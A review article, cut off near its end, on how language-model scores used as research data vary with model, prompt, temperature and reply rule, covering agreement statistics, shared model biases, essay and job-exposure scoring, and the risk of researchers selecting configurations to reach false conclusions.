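# How much language-model scores change with model and prompt, and what that means for policy

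## How language-model scores are made and how their stability is measured

A language-model score is a number or category that a large language model assigns to an item and that people then use as data. Large language models are the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. Economists use them to score job tasks and estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Funders use them to sort grants by topic, and risk analysts use them to grade incidents by severity and attacks by likelihood. Much of the appeal is the low cost. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) made 50,760 model calls to score the safety of 141 chatbot responses, for about $12.

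The same item can get a different score when the model, its version, the wording of the instructions or the random draw changes. Some researchers trust the scores because they match human coders about as well as human coders match each other. Others would not rely on them without human checks, and a third group uses them but measures their error and accounts for it in the results. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether scores vary, whether that variation changes a finding, and whether the changed finding would change a decision.

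### From text to score

Scoring student essays is a good example because *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) documented each step. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English.

A researcher first chooses what to give the model to score. An essay is a fixed text, but a job can be presented as a title, an official description or a single task. The researcher then chooses a rubric, which sets out the criteria and scale. Sunkavalli used the exam's own rubric, which scores five competencies from 0 to 200 points each, in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. The prompt combines the rubric and essay into one set of instructions. Sunkavalli asked for a bare, machine-readable reply of at most 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Another researcher could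 keep the same rubric but add worked examples or ask for reasons before the score. The researcher also chooses a model and version, but the version is not always fixed. Several model names in Sunkavalli's study were aliases, which a vendor can redirect to a new model.

The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose it has to answer with a digit from 1 to 5, and gives 3 a probability of 50%, 4 a probability of 40% and 2 the remaining 10%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026), so the answer is always 3. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the answer is 4 in about two runs out of five. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 sharpens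 them to about 60%, 38% and 2%, and 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

Setting the temperature to 0 mostly hides the inconsistency in scores. A model that favors a score of 3 but gives 4 a 40% probability will return 3 every time, although it is no more certain than before. Messing makes this point and adds that differences in computing infrastructure can still change results at temperature 0. In the essay study, Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7 and then repeated part of the work at 0. This removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the model, but changed each model's average score by no more than 9 points in 1,000.

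Some newer models no longer let the user choose the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error message that a GPT-5 model returns when a user requests a temperature of 0.2, because the model accepts only the default of 1. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Researchers cannot switch sampling off on such models, so they have to measure its effect by running the prompt again.

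The last choice is how to turn the reply into a number. The score can be the most likely token, a sampled token, or the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, which in the example above is 3.3 instead of 3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared these options and found that the average consistently beat the most likely token. Asking the model to reason first often concentrated the probabilities on one score, so the options then gave nearly the same result.

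A reply rule can also fail unnoticed. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model rated the coherence of texts from 0 to 100, and one candidate rule assumed that the first token contained the whole score. It contained only one digit, so a score of 85 would have become 8, and the study's quality filter would have rejected every text without raising an error. The researchers caught this in a check before scoring began and made the model write out the full number, but the model then gave mostly round numbers. Sunkavalli's simpler rule changed a score of 100 to 80 when the scale allowed only 80 or 120.

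*JudgeMoE* (2026) argues that choices like these are part of the measurement, and says any published result should report at least the score range, the reply rule and any use of token probabilities. A score's configuration consists of the model, version, prompt, rubric, sampling settings and reply rule.

### Level, rank and the measures of agreement

Suppose model A scores five jobs for exposure to AI at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.48, and model B scores the same jobs at 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.63. B is 0.15 higher every time. The level, meaning the score itself, differs for every job, while the rank, the job's place in the order, is the same for all five. If an analyst calls a job "highly exposed" above 0.5, A yields no such jobs and B yields three. The common measures of agreement come out very differently for this one pair of models:

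| Measure | What it compares | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement, cutoff 0.5 | Share of jobs with the same label | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa, cutoff 0.5 | Same label, beyond what chance would produce | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Order of the jobs | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Differences between jobs, ignoring a constant gap | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | The scores themselves | 0.54 |

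Percentage agreement depends on where the cutoff lies. If the cutoff moves to 0.7, both models label every job "not highly exposed", so agreement rises to 100% even though the gap of 0.15 remains. Percentage agreement also counts agreement that arises by chance. If two models each mark five of 100 incidents as severe, with only one incident in common, they still agree on 92 incidents, 91 of which neither model marked.

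Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. For the 100 incidents that is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), for example, three models agreed on almost every answer in one category because they nearly always chose "false", yet kappa across the study's comparisons averaged 0.118. But kappa also drops when one label is rare, even if raters seldom differ, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) describe in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. They warn against comparing kappas between studies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures for this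 reason, which seems sensible.

For ordered categories, such as severity from 1 to 5, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The common version, which *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses, squares the distance between grades, so a difference of three grades counts nine times as much as a difference of one. A weighted kappa of 0.6 does not show whether the model grades too high or too low.

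Rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order, and it ignores how high or low the scores are overall. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation also ignores a constant difference between raters. In the essay study, all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores, according to Sunkavalli, ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it.

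The intraclass correlation is the most informative of the group, provided that the analyst says which version it is. It divides the variance that comes from real differences between items by the total variance. The consistency version leaves constant differences between raters out of the total, and the absolute-agreement version counts them:

consistency = item variance / (item variance + noise)

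absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise)

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both consistency and agreement, because consistency clearly above agreement is a sign that some raters score systematically higher than others. For models A and B, consistency is 1.00 and agreement is 0.54, and the whole gap comes from those 0.15 points.

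Both versions depend on how varied the items are. If the five jobs lay half as far apart, with B still 0.15 above A, absolute agreement would fall from 0.54 to 0.23, although neither model had become any worse. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same problem with a related coefficient, which measures how consistent the lines of a checklist are with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, yet the coefficient was 0.52 for both its verdicts and the error-free ones. In simulations at that error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a reliability figure published without the spread of the items.

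### What reruns, other models and human labels can reveal

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, a study of nine models scoring British jobs, set out an error model that fits language-model scores in general. In words:

score = true value + bias shared by all models + deviation of this model + error particular to this item and run

Running the same model again on the same prompt reveals only the random variation between runs, which is one part of the last term. The other part is the model's quirks about particular items, which recur in every run. In the Portuguese essay data, these quirks made up 14.3% of the variance in scores, while differences between runs made up 7.8%. As Sunkavalli writes, "replication sharpens a biased estimate": averaging many runs removes the differences between runs but leaves the quirks and everything else that is wrong with the model's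 scores.

A score can therefore be stable and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored the same responses three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA-3-8B matched human ratings less well, and its correlation with them on mathematics was 0.03. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 models and 541,000 judgments and finds that high agreement between reruns often occurs with severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

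Comparing a model with others shows the third term, its deviation from the rest. Comparing A with B shows a gap of 0.15, but not which model is nearer the truth. Nor can the ten numbers show a shared bias, such as both models scoring every job 0.10 too high. Henseke and colleagues suggest that shared bias could arise for jobs because the models have probably all learned from the same articles and policy papers about what AI can do, so their scores may partly repeat prevailing opinion.

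Where reference answers exist, researchers can count the errors that models share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They were wrong together on 51, and about half of those mistakes came from choosing the label "contradiction" too readily. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.391 on average. A standard formula estimates how many independent raters would provide the same evidence by dividing the number of raters by one plus the correlation times the number of other raters. Here that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), so the nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a figure of 3.5 for a panel of ten, and found that switching to another model family, prompt style or training run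 did not eliminate the shared errors.

Comparing model scores with human scores can reveal the shared term, the error common to all the models, which comparing the models with each other cannot. Two trained raters scored each of the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, and they differed from one another by about 1% of the score range. Averaged over the four essay sets, all eleven models gave lower scores than the raters, by 12% to 31% of the range. The mean of the whole panel was about 19% below the raters. The models' own deviations from that mean ranged from 12 points lower for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 8 points higher for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Some of the 19% could come from a fault in the rubric wording, which was the same for every model, and testing other wordings would help show whether it does.

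People are imperfect raters too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies and measured agreement among the human coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with more reliable coding and 0.28 in the other seven. It is doubtful that labels with an alpha of 0.28 identify a true value, so any correction based on them is doubtful too. The problem is worse for a job's exposure to AI, because nobody can observe the true value directly.

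### Why a cutoff makes levels matter

A rule that selects the top two of the five jobs picks the same two whether A or B did the scoring, but a rule that acts on every job above 0.5 picks different jobs depending on the scorer. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for people rating photographs. Raters only need to order the faces consistently to identify the highest and lowest, but they need to agree on the scores themselves to select faces above a preset score. Many policies depend on a preset score, including pass marks, severity grades that trigger a report, and headline counts of exposed jobs. Switching to ranks does not always help, because the top fifth always contains a fifth of all jobs, however exposed they are.

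A difference in level matters more when more items lie near the cutoff. Two of model A's five jobs are within 0.05 of the cutoff, so a shift that small would be enough to change the count. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of AI systems on German legal reasoning, changing the model that did the marking left the systems' ranking unchanged but moved their average marks, which could change results judged against the pass mark of 50 out of 100.

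Sunkavalli found that, with a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian exam, 56% of all essays would have passed under the human reference scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, which gave the lowest scores of the cheap models. Calibrating the model on 100 human-scored essays cut this share to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed wrongly. The human reference scores came from practice websites and may be inaccurate. On one of the English sets, where a trained rater provided the standard, the uncalibrated models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of essays, with a median of 66%, compared with 4% for a second trained rater.

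## The case for trusting the scores

People who argue for trusting language-model scores usually start with the alternative, which is paying people to read and score the material. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) make this case most fully in *GPT as a measurement tool*. They present GABRIEL, free software that sends every text in a collection to a GPT model with the same prompt and collects the scores in a spreadsheet. Two of the three did this work at OpenAI, which sells access to the models.

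### Cost, coverage and repetition

By their estimate, scoring 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes, such as isolationism, costs $0.14 with the smallest GPT-5 model and $3.46 with the largest. Paying people $15 an hour to do it would cost about $2,600. For 100,000 church sermons, the models would cost $43 to $1,083, and people roughly $700,000. The human costs are estimated from average reading speeds, but even if they are several times too high, people would still cost far more than the models.

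At such prices, researchers can score a whole collection, where paying research assistants would have limited them to a sample. For a history of technology, Asirvatham and colleagues used a small GPT model to check 18 million English Wikipedia article titles three times and ended up with about 37,000 technologies, according to slides from their May 2026 talk.

A human panel is also hard to reassemble once its members have moved on. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, add that long scoring jobs tire people and let their standards drift. Researchers can archive a prompt with the data, and a critic can rerun it on the same texts or with another model. The *GABRIEL* software keeps an audit trail of each run. Repeat runs are cheap enough that researchers can score each text many times and average the results, whereas a person who scored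 the same answer repeatedly would mostly remember the first score. Rubin and Grissom tried up to 50 runs and found that the average stabilized after about ten.

The prompt is only part of the configuration, though. *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025) lists poor reproducibility among the major drawbacks of ChatGPT, because it is closed-source. Researchers can archive a model only if its weights are public. Otherwise, an exact rerun depends on the vendor still offering the same version. Asirvatham and colleagues promise only "consistency good enough for credible measurement", not identical scores.

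### ChatGPT against crowd workers

Low cost is of little use if the scores are poor. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, ran an early comparison of ChatGPT with crowd workers, which later studies extended. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation on social media. The raters judged, for example, whether each text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, whether it favored repealing a key US internet law, and which of 14 policy frames it used.

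Gilardi and colleagues compared labels from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They measured accuracy against labels from trained political science students. ChatGPT, the students and the workers all had the same written instructions, and they hired only US-based workers with approval rates above 90%. On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Two ChatGPT runs gave the same label 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about one thirtieth of the crowd price.

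ChatGPT was clearly more accurate than the crowd workers, but its absolute accuracy was less impressive. Accuracy here means agreement with the students, and Gilardi and colleagues counted only texts that both students had labeled the same way, which excluded many of the hardest texts. Even so, on the simple question of whether a text was about content moderation, ChatGPT was right on 81% of the news articles but only 59% of the newest tweets. The prompt included no examples to help it with tweets about the suspension of particular users. The agreement figures of 91% and 97% compare the model's answers with its own, while the human figures compare answers from different people. Such agreement had a correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy in this study.

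Later studies tested better models. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists studies in which GPT-4 outperformed human annotators on political tweets and open-source models outperformed crowd workers. *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* tested GPT-4 and two open-source models with the original instructions on a larger set of 9,777 texts. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues, who also compared chatbots with conventional classifiers, concluded that chatbots are sometimes reliable text annotators.

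### People as the benchmark

Defenders of the scores now go beyond comparisons with crowd workers, who set a low standard. They argue that trained raters also disagree with one another, so it is unfair to expect a model to match a human label every time. One of Asirvatham and colleagues' slides is headed "The relevant ceiling is human agreement".

On some tasks, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on everyday digital work, had GPT-5.4 and two people score the same 72 parts of its rubrics. Cohen's kappa was 0.63 between the model and the people and 0.64 between the two people. On another task, judging whether a web page supported a claim, kappa was 0.71 between the model and people and 0.81 between the people.

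Rubin and Grissom had six models score 188 written answers and 124 interviews in which aspiring school principals in Tennessee discussed hiring teachers. The best models, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, often agreed more closely with the average human score than the human scorers did with one another. Agreement was higher on concrete criteria, such as which of two candidates a principal preferred, than on how convincing the reasoning was.

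This comparison favors the models. Suppose any two people's scores correlate at 0.60 because each person adds independent noise. A third person who is just as good would correlate with the average of the two at 0.67, because averaging removes some of the noise. A model that correlated with that average at 0.65 would seem to beat people, but it would be slightly worse than the third person.

Asirvatham and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing each person with the average of the other raters. They tested 23 measures: the formality and politeness of texts, and 21 expert-coded features of countries' political systems. GPT-5 matched the consensus better than individual people did on 13 measures and worse on three, with no significant difference on the other seven. This is good evidence that a leading model can take the place of an additional human rater on tasks like these.

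They also ran checks that do not depend on human labels. A model might guess a county's environmental rules from its politics without using the relevant passages, so they removed those passages from reports on each county. Scores for strict environmental regulation fell by 81%, while scores for business taxes, which should have stayed the same, changed by less than 10%. In another check, scores for residents' willingness to borrow tracked county credit data released only after the models were trained. Such checks are stronger evidence than agreement with people, but they require an observable outcome.

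### Rewording the instructions for people and models

Critics often object that a small change in the prompt can change the score. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked whether people's answers change in the same way. They wrote one basic instruction for rating how offensive a text was and another for naming the emotion in a text, then made nine altered versions of each for the human study. Some changes, such as a typing error or a different order of the labels, should not matter, but others, such as new labels or a request to state one's confidence, might.

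Ten people rated each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Five open models answered 100 times per text and version. Li and colleagues measured how much each alteration changed the distribution of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases the more they differ. The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models.

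But people were probably not the more sensitive group. With only ten answers each, two groups would differ by chance even with identical instructions, and Li and colleagues think this explains the higher human figure. The differences between alterations are more informative. On the offensiveness task, adding the word "or" to the list of labels shifted the models' answers by 0.03 to 0.10, while changing the number of grades on the scale shifted them by 0.35 to 0.57. The same two changes shifted people's answers by 0.31 and 0.35. Across all the alterations, the standard deviation was 0.14 for the models and only 0.03 for people.

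Eight of the 18 altered versions shifted people's answers by a statistically significant amount, including one that replaced the emotion labels with synonyms. The test treats all answers as independent although each person rated 20 texts, so it may overstate the number of real shifts. The defenders are right that rewording affects people too, but some changes that should not matter, such as reordering the labels, affected these models more.

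The five models were fairly small, and the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive. Asirvatham and colleagues had a GPT model score 300 passages from State of the Union speeches with 100 very different rewrites of their standard prompt. The average correlation with the standard prompt's scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, depending on the attribute. That is reassuring about the order of the passages, but a correlation does not test whether the scores were higher or lower overall.

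### Errors that an average hides

Agreement with people can be high on average and still poor on a particular task. In Asirvatham and colleagues' largest test, GPT models answered more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions about texts from over 300 datasets. The best models had a median accuracy of 85%, but at the tenth percentile accuracy was around 50% or somewhat higher, and a coin toss would get 50%. According to the slides, estimates of a task's difficulty predicted where accuracy would be low, which gives researchers some warning before they rely on the scores.

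Whether the remaining errors do harm depends on where they fall. If they are random, they largely cancel when a researcher compares the averages of two groups. If the model errs in one direction for one group, they do not:

measured difference = true difference + difference in average error

Suppose two groups of texts truly average 5.0 and 5.2, and the model scores the first group 0.4 too high. The first group then appears better by 0.2. The model could still agree well with people on individual texts, because the scores of individual texts often differ by several points.

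*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote captions, some expecting a human to grade them and others expecting ChatGPT. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions using the same instructions. ChatGPT gave higher average grades to the people who expected a human grader, while the students gave significantly higher grades to those who expected ChatGPT. A researcher with only ChatGPT's grades would have reported the opposite effect from one with only the students' grades, and neither set can be treated as the truth.

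Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that scores standing in for a better measure can bias the results unless researchers use a validation sample to measure the error and correct for it. They cite *Large Language Models* (2025) by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan on this point.

### Three models and one ranking of jobs

When there is no outcome to check scores against, defenders can point to agreement between models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is one of the best examples. It scored job tasks by how feasible it would be for AI to learn them through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Because earlier work had found that job-exposure scores can vary a lot with the model, the study used Gemini 3.8 Flash for the main results and GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 as checks. Each model scored 17,951 tasks from O*NET,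 a US database of occupations.

The rubric starts with a gate. If a task requires a physical body, as washing dishes does, it scores 0. For every other task the model rates eight properties from 1 to 10, including how easily software could simulate the work and how clearly someone could verify the result. The average of the eight ratings then becomes a score from 0 to 100:

task score = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

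An average rating of 5.5 gives a score of 50. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

The occupation scores of any two models correlated at about 0.97, and the rank correlations were almost the same. For single tasks the correlations were 0.87 to 0.90. The levels agreed less well:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
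| Average occupation score | 29.0 | 29.3 | 33.1 |
| Share of tasks scored 0 | 43.9% | 42.8% | 43.5% |
| Average score of tasks that passed the gate | 52.0 | 52.1 | 59.6 |

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink conclude that their index is highly robust to the choice of model. That holds for the ranking of occupations, but a count of occupations above a fixed score would probably be larger with GLM-5.3, which gave higher scores to the tasks that passed the gate.

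They did not test why the models agreed, for example by removing the gate, so any explanation is an inference. The gate probably accounts for much of the agreement. Any two models made the same decision there on 94% to 95% of tasks, and more than four tasks in ten scored 0. The published figures imply that task scores would have correlated at about 0.74 even if the models had scored the remaining tasks independently. Averaging probably helped too. An occupation has about 20 tasks, so a model's quirks on single tasks partly cancel out, which would explain why occupation scores correlated more highly than task scores. The rubric also split a vague question into eight narrower ones and required the model to justify each rating before giving it. The high agreement fits Rubin and Grissom's finding that agreement is higher on concrete criteria.

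This kind of agreement cannot rule out a shared bias, and one comparison suggests there may be one. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an older one by Eloundou and colleagues, which measures whether a language model could halve the time a task takes and has labels from both GPT-4 and people. With all tasks included, Gemini's occupation scores correlated at 0.91 with GPT-4's labels and 0.85 with the human ones. With only the tasks that passed the gate, the correlations dropped to 0.38 and −0.10. Much of the original agreement was therefore about which tasks need a body. On the rest, Gemini's scores correlated modestly with GPT-4's labels and hardly at all with people's.

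The models may share a bias about office work that people do not have. But the two indices are also based on different questions, and the human labels may be noisier, so a low correlation does not prove that the models are wrong. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink accept that language models' biases may be correlated, and they propose checking the index against actual automation.

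## The case that the choice of model and prompt can decide the result

Researchers usually collect scores to test a claim, such as that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A model can agree with human coders on most texts and still get that comparison wrong. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by redoing the labeling from 21 published studies with 18 models. Even the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. When they deliberately searched for a wrong conclusion, Baumann and colleagues nearly always found a model and prompt that produced one.

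The title refers to p-hacking. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until the p-value drops below that line. Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" both for trying different models and prompts in this way and for reaching a wrong conclusion by accident. "Hacking" is a misleading word for the accidental kind, because those researchers follow standard practice and are unlucky in their configuration.

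### How the study decided which conclusions were wrong

The 37 labeling tasks included identifying the topics of congressional bills, judging the politeness of requests between Wikipedia editors, and detecting whether 11-year-olds in 1969 mentioned being a housewife when they imagined their lives at 25. Eleven tasks used the tweets and news articles from Gilardi and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with crowd workers. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B, small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-4o. Each task had five to seven prompts, taken from earlier research where possible, and just over a third of all prompts were paraphrases. The models produced 13 million labels at a temperature of 0. Running the two OpenAI models cost about $520.

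Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. About half the groupings came from information recorded with the texts, such as the author's party or gender. The researchers generated the rest automatically, by splitting the texts by length, by keyword or at random.

For each hypothesis they ran the same logistic regression twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's:

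logit P(y = 1) = α + βx

Here y is the label, x shows which group the text belongs to, and β is positive if the label is more common in the group with x = 1. The regression on human labels set the "correct" conclusion, which could be a significant positive difference, a significant negative one or no significant difference. A model's labels could then lead to four kinds of error. A false positive is a significant difference where the human labels show none, and a missed effect is the reverse. A wrong sign is a significant difference in the opposite direction from the one the human labels show. The fourth error is a wrong estimate of the difference's size, which can occur even when both regressions find a significant difference in the same direction.

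Two definitions carry most of the argument. Let Φ be the set of reasonable configurations for a task, and let W(h, φ) be 1 if configuration φ gives a wrong conclusion on hypothesis h and 0 if it does not. Then:

risk(h) = (sum of W(h, φ) over all φ in Φ) / (number of configurations in Φ)

feasibility(h) = 1 if W(h, φ) = 1 for at least one φ in Φ, and 0 otherwise

Risk is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration, meaning a model paired with a prompt, gives a wrong conclusion. Feasibility is whether at least one such configuration exists. With 18 models and five prompts, there are 90 configurations. If two of them produce a false positive for a hypothesis, the risk for that hypothesis is about 2%. Feasibility is still 1, because someone who tries all 90 will find those two.

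### Errors without any intent

Baumann and colleagues averaged the risk over hypotheses and tasks, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect:

overall risk = (false-positive rate + missed-effect rate + wrong-sign rate) / 2

The false-positive rate is a share of the hypotheses without an effect, and the other two are shares of those with one. The results for four of the models, and for labels assigned at random, were:

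| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 25.8% | 29.3% | 25.7% | 26.3% | 8.0% |
| Missed effect | 59.1% | 37.0% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 93.0% |
| Wrong sign | 15.7% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk | 50.3% | 36.6% | 31.6% | 31.2% | 52.6% |
| Average error in effect size | 77.1% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 40.5% | – |

The smallest model was hardly better than random labels. Larger models missed fewer effects and got the direction of fewer wrong, but their false-positive rate was no lower. For all 18 models it was between about 26% and 33%, whereas a test at the 0.05 level should produce about 5%. This is probably the most worrying result in the study, because false positives get published as findings.

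The last row covers only cases where the model's labels led to the right conclusion, and it includes both exaggerated and understated effects. Even for GPT-4o, only 2.7% of the correctly identified effects were within 10% of the size estimated from the human labels.

These averages combine tasks with very different risks. GPT-4o's risk was 2% for judging whether a Reddit joke was popular. It ranged from 7% to 51% across the eleven tasks from Gilardi and colleagues, with the lowest risk for judging whether a news article was relevant and the highest for classifying how tweets from January 2023 framed content moderation. Risk was also higher when a result was close to the significance threshold. When the p-value from human labels was just above 0.05, the false-positive rate approached 70%. The rate was lower further from the threshold, but still substantial.

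High accuracy did not guarantee a low risk. Baumann and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with the human labels. One task had a score of 96% and a risk of 16%, while another had a score of 93% and a risk of 50%.

Errors that fall mostly in one group do not cancel out, and even a few can produce a statistically significant result. Suppose two groups of 1,000 texts each contain exactly 100 about immigration. A model labels the second group perfectly but wrongly labels 40 other texts in the first group as being about immigration, perhaps because their authors often mention borders. The model labels 98% of all the texts correctly, but it finds 140 immigration texts in the first group and 100 in the second, a difference with a p-value of about 0.006.

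Results can change between runs even when accuracy is stable. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, note that a few changed labels can move a regression estimate if they fall on influential observations. On three datasets, they found that the choice of how to measure a concept could reverse the sign of a coefficient. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar headline performance can differ enough to affect scientific conclusions.

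### Human agreement as a guide

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much people agree on a task and how risky it is to hand that task to a model. They advise against using high agreement to justify dropping human checks.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. To get clean labels, the study had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so agreement was automatically perfect for most of the tasks where it could be calculated, and only five had any other value. The study therefore shows that risk can be high on texts that people agree about, but it could hardly have detected a link between risk and how much the annotators agreed before the filtering.

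On those five tasks they also tried the alternative annotator test, which asks whether a model matches the consensus at least as well as individual annotators. On most of the tasks, models that did better on this test also had a lower risk, but passing it did not guarantee correct conclusions. This counts against the argument that a model is good enough once it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Such a model could replace one annotator on a team and still distort a comparison, because its errors recur across the whole dataset, while different people's errors partly cancel out.

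### Choosing the configuration on purpose

To measure feasibility, Baumann and colleagues checked whether at least one of their configurations gave each kind of wrong conclusion:

| Wrong conclusion | Any of the 18 models | Only the seven best models | Seven best, with two prompts for the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| Hidden effect | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
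| Reversed effect | 68.3% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

Some choice of model and prompt also gave the correct conclusion for 99.2% of the hypotheses without an effect and 96.2% of those with one, so a researcher could have supported either conclusion for most of the hypotheses.

The middle column is more relevant to current practice, since a reviewer might well object to a one-billion-parameter model. Reversing an effect is much harder with good models, but producing or hiding one remains easy. The last column requires two prompts to give the same wrong answer, and it shows that a second prompt offers little protection if the researcher can choose it too.

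In Baumann and colleagues' regression predicting where wrong conclusions would occur, the type of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, which seems to contradict all this. Yet they also write that a handful of paraphrases is enough to make almost anything look significant.

The first statement is about an average, and the second is about a search for a single case. Suppose each of 90 configurations gives a false positive on a different, random 3% of hypotheses. Knowing which configuration a researcher used then doesn't help predict the risk of a false positive, because it is always 3%. But someone who tries all 90 will find at least one false positive for 94% of the hypotheses (1 − 0.97^90). Real configurations make more errors than this and share many of them, but trying many still makes a false positive easier to find.

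Both statements also need qualification. The regression included only two features of a prompt, whether it contained worked examples and whether it was short or detailed, so it did not test the effect of paraphrasing. It also included accuracy as a separate predictor, and accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points, on average, between the best and worst prompts. Together, the predictors explained only 15% of the variation. The feasibility rates come from searches over models as well as prompts, so they do not show how much a researcher could achieve by paraphrasing the prompt for one fixed model.

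### The comparison with p-hacking

Baumann and colleagues distinguish LLM hacking from p-hacking because LLM hacking changes the labeled data rather than how researchers analyze it. Dallas Card disagrees in *Language Model Hacking*, a blog post about their study. He considers labeling by a model a form of data analysis, so he sees LLM hacking as a special case of p-hacking with many more choices. Researchers who used older text classifiers could also try different models and settings, but with a language model they can try any prompt that sounds plausible.

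Card is probably right about the principle, but in practice a researcher who wanted to manipulate human labels would have to recruit and instruct new coders for every attempt, while trying a new prompt takes little effort. Rerunning the published analysis is also a poor check for manipulation. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) notes that the reported configuration may well give the same result again, even if the researcher chose it for that result.

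Thomas and colleagues tested deliberate selection on newer models without treating human labels as the truth. In one task, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Public chatbots did not exist yet, so the correct share was 0%. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The study covered 11 configurations and 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026.

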